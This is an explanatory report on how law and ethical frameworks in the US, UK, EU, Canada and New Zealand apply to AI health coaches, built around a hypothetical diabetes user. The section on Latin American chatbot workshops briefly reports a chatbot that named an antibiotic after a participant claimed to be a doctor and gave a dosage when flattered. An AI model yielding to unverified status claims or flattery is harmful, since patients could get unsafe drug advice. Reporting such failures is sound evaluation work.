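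The FDA still does not regulate low-risk wellness products, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. Whether a product qualifies depends heavily on its claims. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to market their products for general wellness and avoid references to specific diseases. An AI coach sold for "healthy eating" could therefore stay unregulated, while the same coach sold for diabetes might count as a medical device.

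The legal exemption for decision-support software does not cover Nadia's coach, because it applies only to software for health professionals. But the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against many low-risk apps that help patients manage a disease without suggesting specific treatments. A coach that calculates insulin doses would need much closer scrutiny than one that moves a lunch reminder, although a missed meal can be dangerous for someone taking insulin.

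### Washington and other states

Some states have filled part of the gap that HIPAA leaves. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect more health data than the service requires, and separate consent to share it. Users can sue, which is unusual for an American privacy law.

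The act protects only Washington residents and people whose data a company collects in the state, so it would rarely help someone in Nadia's position, near Detroit. It gives users a right to delete their data but not to correct it. The act might not treat an ethnicity label alone as health data, though it is more likely to cover a guess that a woman with diabetes is fasting.

About 20 states have general privacy laws. Most of these require consent before a company processes sensitive data such as ethnic origin or religion, and most let residents correct mistakes. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that residents can ask to see the inferences a company has drawn about them. State attorneys general enforce most of these laws, and residents generally cannot sue over a wrong inference.

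State laws on AI in health care mainly require disclosure. California clinics must label AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Since January 2026, Texas has required care providers to tell patients about their use of AI. The same Texas law bans AI designed to discriminate unlawfully, but worse results for one group are not enough to prove intent. A developer who never tested the coach on Somali users would probably not violate this ban.

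### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and British courts do not have to follow the CJEU's newer rulings, but the outcome for this coach would probably be the same. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, a guess about ethnicity or religion is sensitive data if a company makes it deliberately or uses it to treat someone differently, however unsure the company is. This test is better than the CJEU's broad wording because it covers the coach but not the bookshop. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions but kept stricter rules for those that rely on sensitive data.

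The Equality Act 2010 applies to businesses and public services in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland has separate laws. Unlike Section 1557, it covers religion as well as race. It also protects people who are treated worse because of a trait that someone wrongly thinks they have. NHS bodies must also consider how their decisions, including buying a health coach, affect equality. Someone who believes a service has discriminated against her can sue, usually within six months, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate.

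The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates health software with a medical purpose, under regulations from 2002. Much of this software has fallen into the lowest risk class, where makers assess their own products. Since June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor devices already in use and report serious incidents. The MHRA set up a commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care. A wrong assumption about fasting would concern the regulator only if it made a medical device unsafe.

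### A wrong assumption about one person

Discrimination law deals with worse treatment linked to a group, and in Europe this can include treatment based on a mistaken assumption about one person. If the British version of the coach cancels Nadia's lunch reminder because it wrongly classifies her as a fasting Muslim, and would have kept the reminder for another woman with similar data, she could argue that it treated her worse because of religion.

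EU law can also protect someone harmed by a decision about an ethnic group she doesn't belong to. In a 2015 case, a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and the CJEU ruled that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. But EU-wide law covers religious discrimination only at work, so Nadia would depend on national law if she faced it elsewhere.

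These discrimination claims require a disadvantage. An unwanted lentil recipe is unlikely to count. A reply that attributes an immigrant's distress to her immigration status might count if it omits the help with rent that another user would have received, but she cannot see the other user's reply. European courts can shift the burden of proof to the company once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination. The best evidence would be a counterfactual audit, which few individual users could run.

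The right to correction looks more promising, since the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. How much it helps depends on what the company has stored:

| What the company holds | Can Nadia have it corrected? |
|---|---|
| "Fasts during Ramadan" | Yes, because it is false |
| "92% likely to fast" | Perhaps, because the company can reply that this was its honest estimate |
| "Muslim family" | No, because it is true, even if the advice based on it is wrong |
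| Nothing beyond the chat itself | There is no entry to correct |

The second row is the most debatable. The ICO advises companies to label guesses as guesses, which stops others from mistaking them for facts but also makes them harder to challenge as false. Nadia's best answer is a 2017 ruling in which the CJEU treated opinions and assessments about a person as personal data and tied their accuracy to the purpose of keeping them. The purpose here is to plan her meals, and an estimate that removes a lunch she eats fails at that purpose. The argument is good, but a court might still accept the company's reply.

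The case in the last row will become more common as LLMs replace stored profiles. A model can pick up a cue from a recipe and adapt one reply without saving any label. If the user asks what the model has assumed about her, its answer may not reveal this, as happened in the experiments on implicit personalisation. The reply is personal data, and she could have it deleted, but the model might make the same assumption in the next conversation.

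To show that the entry is false, Nadia also has to tell the company that she eats during Ramadan, which she wanted to keep private. Under the GDPR, she can instead withdraw her consent to guesses about her religion and have the existing ones deleted, without explaining why. That right is more useful to her than correction. In an American state without a general privacy law, a company that sells the coach directly to her might have no duty to do either.

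If an AI health coach's mistake injures a user, other laws apply. American and British courts can award damages for negligence. New EU rules on defective products, which explicitly cover software, apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose the coach wrongly assumes a user is fasting for Ramadan and cancels her lunch reminder, and she takes her insulin without eating and collapses. Under these rules, she could claim compensation if she proved that the coach was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A user who only gets Ramadan recipes she did not ask for has no such claim.

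## What do ethical and community frameworks add?

In many places, the law does not require the company behind Nadia's coach to test the app on Somali speakers, or to ask a community before collecting data about its members. Hospitals, researchers and Indigenous organisations have proposed voluntary frameworks that go further. Under most of these, developers should check for bias and involve the people affected, but the frameworks differ on who should have the final say.

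| Framework | Who decides | What it asks for | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four imperatives | Leaders of US health systems | Checks before purchase and monitoring afterwards | One author's argument, built on earlier frameworks |
| NHS Race and Health Observatory report | NHS bodies, after involving communities early | Racial equity in all NHS uses of AI | A meeting of national organisations |
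| STANDING Together | People who compile or use health datasets | A record of who is in the data and who is missing | An international consensus of experts |
| World Health Organization (WHO) guidance | Governments, developers and care providers | Safeguards from design onwards, with independent audits | An expert group |
| OCAP | First Nations in Canada | Community ownership and control of data | First Nations' experience of research |
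| CARE | Indigenous peoples worldwide | Collective benefit and authority over data | Work by Indigenous data networks |

None of these frameworks is based on a trial showing that it helps patients. Trial evidence matters less for frameworks that assert rights. A people's right to control its own data does not depend on whether this improves health, just as patients may see their medical records whether or not reading them makes them healthier. Trial evidence matters more for a checklist meant to reduce bias, which a hospital could test by introducing it in half of its clinics first.

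### Hospitals as customers

Runquist addresses the leaders who choose, introduce and monitor AI tools, because a hospital can refuse to buy a tool, while a patient cannot negotiate with the company that makes it. The paper gives these leaders four imperatives. They should set up oversight before introducing a tool, insist that the seller disclose how it works, make fairness part of everyday care, and be open about any gaps between groups. The paper also assigns specific decisions to specific leaders and supplies a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase, along with the sample contract clauses. Runquist presents this as a practical version of existing frameworks, not as a new one.

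Contracts are the most useful part of the idea because they can turn a principle into an enforceable duty. A hospital buying Nadia's coach could, for example, require the company to report errors separately for patients who use interpreters, and reserve the right to cancel if a serious gap remains after 90 days. The company would then have to report those errors even if the federal government abolishes model cards.

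Bruce (2026), in *HR 1 is changing how health systems buy AI*, reports that American health systems are applying much stricter standards to AI purchases ahead of Medicaid cuts in 2027. This will help minority patients only if those standards include fairness. A hospital that is short of money, however, may ask only whether the coach saves nurses' time.

In England, the NHS Race and Health Observatory gives similar advice. It is an independent body that the NHS set up in 2021 to examine ethnic inequalities in health. It held a meeting on AI in July 2026 and published a report in September. Its *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) calls for patients from diverse communities to be involved early. This is sensible because a developer can easily change a question about fasting before launch, but may have to rebuild an app that has no way to record the answer.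 The Observatory makes recommendations to national leaders but cannot order a hospital to follow them.

### Standards for data and large models

STANDING Together deals with an earlier stage, the datasets developers use to build their tools. Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston of University Hospitals Birmingham led the project. It aimed to produce standards for diverse and inclusive datasets, according to the NHS page *striving for health equity*. The final version has 29 recommendations, 18 on documenting a dataset and 11 on using one.

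Suppose the training data for Nadia's coach cover 9,000 people, of whom 12 speak Somali, and receptionists guessed some of the recorded ethnicities. Under the recommendations, whoever compiled the data should disclose such gaps and explain how staff recorded ethnicity. The coach's developer should identify in advance which groups might be at risk, test the app on them and report the results. These steps would let a clinic in a Somali neighbourhood see that the coach was largely untested on its patients, though they would not add any Somali speakers to the data.

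The WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle several kinds of input such as text and images, makes more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and care providers. One is that governments should require independent audits of widely used models after release, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, race or disability. These audits can assess what a hospital's checklist can't, because a hospital that buys an AI coach may have no access to the underlying model.

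### The Havasupai case

These frameworks mostly treat privacy as something each patient controls by giving or refusing consent. A dispute in Arizona shows why individual consent may not be enough.

The Havasupai are a tribe of several hundred people who live in the Grand Canyon and have high rates of type 2 diabetes. From 1990, members gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University in the hope of learning why. The consent form referred more broadly to the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of the tribe's ancestors. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account that its people originated in the canyon.

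Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's research presentation at the university. The tribe sued. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. The two sides settled, so no court decided whether the research had been lawful. The geneticist responsible, Therese Markow, maintained that the participants had given permission for wider studies.

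A clearer form would have solved part of this problem, since members could have agreed to the diabetes research and refused the rest. But even with a perfect form, 100 members of a tribe of 650 might freely agree to a study of schizophrenia. If the study found an unusually high genetic risk, employers and neighbours might think differently of all 650. The other 550 could not prevent this by refusing to give blood.

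Health apps create the same problem without collecting blood. If 100 Somali users let a life insurer study their records and the insurer finds a high rate of kidney disease, it may become wary of every applicant with a Somali name.

### Community control of data

Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about their members, lands and communities, is a response to cases like this. It lets the community decide as well as the individual. A researcher who wants to use a tribe's health records for a new purpose would need the tribe's permission, and each member could still refuse to take part.

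First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in the late 1990s. Under these principles, a First Nation owns its information collectively, controls how others collect and use it, and can see it wherever it is held. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three easier to enforce. For example, a community that keeps the data on its own server can cut off a company's access instead of relying on the company to keep a promise.

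The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are broader and do not require possession. Indigenous data experts published them in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet every FAIR principle and still harm the people it describes, because data that is easier to reuse is also easier to misuse.

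In New Zealand, Māori data sovereignty has influenced official health policy. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations* (Khan, Bear and colleagues, 2026) describes health ministry guidance that calls for an "ongoing and active partnership" with Māori, modern consent processes and more local control of data. To benefit from that control, Māori organisations also need accurate data, because they can hardly use health records to plan services if the records leave out a fifth of Māori.

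Khan and colleagues reviewed 18 publications on AI and Indigenous health from five countries, and 15 stressed involving Indigenous people in design. Because the publications draw on the same principles, their agreement is weak evidence that involvement improves a tool. The review also contains more specific advice, such as testing any system trained on non-Indigenous patients before using it in an Indigenous clinic.

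The researchers, several of whom are First Nations or Métis, used this literature to build a framework of questions in six areas, including bias, accountability and affordability. They want developers and Indigenous partners to work through the questions together during design, testing and use. They acknowledge that the aims can conflict, because a more personalised tool may need more data, which makes privacy and community control harder to protect. They say nobody has validated the framework yet.

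### Health chatbots in Latin America

*Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to involve people. In May and June 2024, the team held eight workshops in Peru, Argentina and the United Kingdom, attended by 108 people. Eleven of them took part in a London pilot that served only to improve the method. The other 97 were 50 members of the public and 47 professionals, including doctors, community health workers and AI researchers. The two groups met separately so that patients would not feel judged by doctors and doctors could speak frankly about patients.

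Each workshop lasted five hours, including long breaks, and participants received their country's minimum hourly wage. In the morning, they looked at simple drawings of people talking and made up stories about them. This let participants draw on their own experience without revealing their medical history. After lunch, they talked to a chatbot that played a character from their story.

Participants wanted a health assistant that could help people between appointments and knew which local clinic to suggest, which foods were available and what they cost. One participant in Huancayo suggested offering it through WhatsApp, which does not need a fast connection. They did not want it to diagnose, prescribe, pretend to be human or exploit their data, and they feared that it would replace staff or use empathy to sell services. The chatbot's behaviour justified some of this caution. It refused to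 recommend treatment until a professional in Córdoba told it that it was talking to a doctor, and then it named an antibiotic. When flattered, it gave a dosage for another drug.

The workshops led Peters and colleagues to revise their list of what a culturally appropriate chatbot needs to consider. They had started from an existing list of cultural elements for language software, in which the single item on relationships was mainly about the two speakers, such as a difference in age that calls for a more polite form of address. But participants kept describing health decisions that involved people outside the conversation. Some older patients in Lima, for example, could not get seen at a clinic without an adult child. The researchers replaced the relationship item with six, including family dependence, responsibilities to relatives and the role of the community.

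They also added practical conditions such as transport, crime and the supply of medicines. If an assistant recommends an electric air filter to a woman who has frequent power cuts and no glass in her windows, the advice will seem out of touch with her life, even if the assistant is well adapted to her culture.

The new list does not mean that a chatbot should always involve the family. In Huancayo, a participant described husbands and in-laws who stop women from going to the doctor. A designer who has learned only that families matter in Peru could build a chatbot that makes this worse.

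The study is limited because its chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model, and all its workshops were in Spanish, although Peru has 48 Indigenous languages. Most importantly, nobody has yet built a chatbot to the new requirements and tested whether it gives patients better advice. The study shows that participation can change what designers think they should build, which is a necessary first step, but not that it improves patients' health.

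### The diabetes coach under two frameworks

Imagine that the company behind Nadia's coach offers it to a hospital near Detroit and to a clinic run by a First Nation across the border in Ontario. The hospital follows the four imperatives and the First Nation follows OCAP. Their demands might look like this:

| Decision | Hospital | First Nation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to introduce the coach | Hospital leaders decide after checking it for bias | The Nation decides through its own government |
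| Where the glucose readings go | The company can store them within limits set by the contract | The Nation holds them or chooses who does |
| Whether to compare errors between groups | The hospital should make any gap visible | The Nation decides who makes the comparison and who sees it |
| Whether to train a new model on the readings | It depends on the contract, the law and patients' consent | The Nation must also agree |

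The sharpest conflict is over publishing comparisons of error rates. Suppose the coach gives bad advice to 20% of the Nation's users and 10% of other users. Hospital leaders who want to make disparities visible would have good reason to publish these figures. The Nation might want the company to fix the fault but object to publication, because it has seen too many reports that present its members as a health problem. Yet if the figures stay secret, another First Nation could buy the same faulty coach. Sharing them privately with other First Nations would avoid most of the harm from both publication and secrecy.

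Neither framework would help Nadia much. The hospital could find that the coach works as well on average for Arab American patients as for other patients, and never notice that the coach had cancelled her lunch reminder. OCAP is specific to First Nations, and Muslims near Detroit have no government that could exercise the same powers.

Two other proposals come closer. *The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health* recommends monitoring for "misrecognition" once a tool is in use. For a coach, that could mean counting how often users restore a reminder the software has removed. Peters and colleagues suggest asking whether a chatbot needs information about who else is present before it raises a sensitive subject. A designer who asked this might have kept the word "lunch" off Nadia's lock screen.

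### What small clinics can afford

Checks on an AI health coach cost small clinics more per patient. If an audit costs $20,000, a health system with 200,000 patients pays 10 cents per patient, while a clinic with 2,000 pays $10. The clinic may also have too few Somali or Native American patients to detect a gap in how well the coach works for them, however much it spends.

Runquist proposes a tiered approach, with separate expectations for small health systems and safety-net systems, which treat many patients who are poor or uninsured. This is reasonable, but it could leave the patients most at risk with the least rigorous checks. Clinics could reduce that danger by pooling results. For example, ten clinics with 20 Somali patients each could analyse results for all 200.

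Khan and colleagues recognise that many Indigenous communities are short of staff and money, and they recommend funding for training and infrastructure. They also cite New Zealand's health ministry, which notes that in some places another programme might narrow health gaps more than new technology would. A clinic that can't afford to check an AI coach properly might do better to hire a part-time community health worker, especially since the best evidence for cultural tailoring in diabetes comes from programmes run by people.

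### Consultation without power

A company can hold a workshop, photograph the participants and change nothing, which critics call tokenism. Even Peters and colleagues' careful study left the main decisions to the researchers, who chose the topic, analysed the recordings and wrote the requirements. They discuss this imbalance and worked with local organisers to reduce it. They also spent the first half of each workshop on health conversations in general, so that participants could conclude that technology was not the answer, but every workshop then moved on to chatbots.

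Proposals to give communities more power range from advice to a veto. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* (Bazzano, Mantsios and colleagues, 2025) recommends including community members on oversight committees, alongside ethicists and data scientists. Its best example is hotel software for organising room cleaning, which had unintentionally increased cleaners' workload. Workers, union leaders and academics examined the problem together, and the cleaners knew about a harm that software designed to measure efficiency could easily miss.

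Uché Blackstock, an emergency physician, argues in KFF's *AI in Health Care* (2026) that communities should shape AI governance rather than leave it to regulators and review boards. The blueprint from the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, goes furthest by calling for community veto power over health AI, according to Digital Health Insights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026).

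A veto is the surest protection against tokenism, because a company cannot ignore someone who can stop the launch. However, a few representatives could block a tool that many patients want. A veto is therefore easier to justify for a hospital that enrols patients automatically than for an app that people choose to download.

### Who speaks for a community

Any collective decision needs someone to make it. First Nations have governments that can sign an agreement, although many members live in distant cities and some will disagree with their leaders. Khan and colleagues respond that each Indigenous community has to adapt their framework to its own institutions. This works less well for migrants and religious minorities, who often have several rival organisations or none.

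Consulting a community can also miss users like Nadia, who hide that they do not fast. If the company consulted a committee at her family's mosque, the members would probably ask for a better Ramadan mode, with meal plans and advice on tablets, which would help Nadia's sister. A woman who secretly eats lunch is unlikely to join the committee, and even less likely to tell it that she is not fasting. Peters and colleagues' method partly solves this, because a participant could tell a story about an invented woman who does not fast without admitting that it was about herself.

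Collective and individual rights can also conflict. Under the principles of Te Mana Raraunga, New Zealand's Māori Data Sovereignty Network, collective Māori rights prevail over individual ones in some contexts. The community has the stronger claim when a use of data affects people who never agreed to it, as in a genetic study that could affect every member of a tribe. But individuals have the stronger claim when only their own advice is at stake, as with a lunch reminder.

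### Principles without enforcement

A hospital can endorse a voluntary framework without following it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites several surveys of American hospitals. In one, 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. In another, 70.7% of the hospitals that had adopted AI checked its accuracy, but only 56.9% checked it for bias. The surveys do not show how thorough the checks were or whether anyone acted on the results.

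The NHS Race and Health Observatory wants anti-racism requirements to be mandatory across AI (Bone, 2026, *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body*). *Governance for anti-racist AI in healthcare* proposes requiring developers to include Black researchers and community members, and auditing tools for anti-Black bias. An inclusion rule is easy to enforce, but a company could comply by inviting people and ignoring their advice. Audits are harder to satisfy superficially because they examine what the tool does.

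Principles can have some influence before they become law. *Ethical Considerations in Health Technology Assessment for Precision Medicine* asked a panel of experts in Greece which ethical criteria health authorities should use when assessing new technology. The panel readily accepted criteria on detecting bias and on human oversight. The study attributes this to panel members already regarding these as professional obligations, partly because of STANDING Together and the EU's AI Act, even though the act's high-risk duties do not apply yet.

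Professional habits lapse easily, however, when nobody is clearly responsible for them. The NHS is handing more purchasing decisions to local bodies, and the NHS Race and Health Observatory's *How can commissioning support anti-racism* warns that this may make it harder to hold anyone accountable for racial equity. Contracts, Runquist's main tool, at least name a responsible party. But they bind only the company and the hospital, so if the company broke its promise to test the coach on people like Nadia, it would normally be up to the hospital to enforce it.
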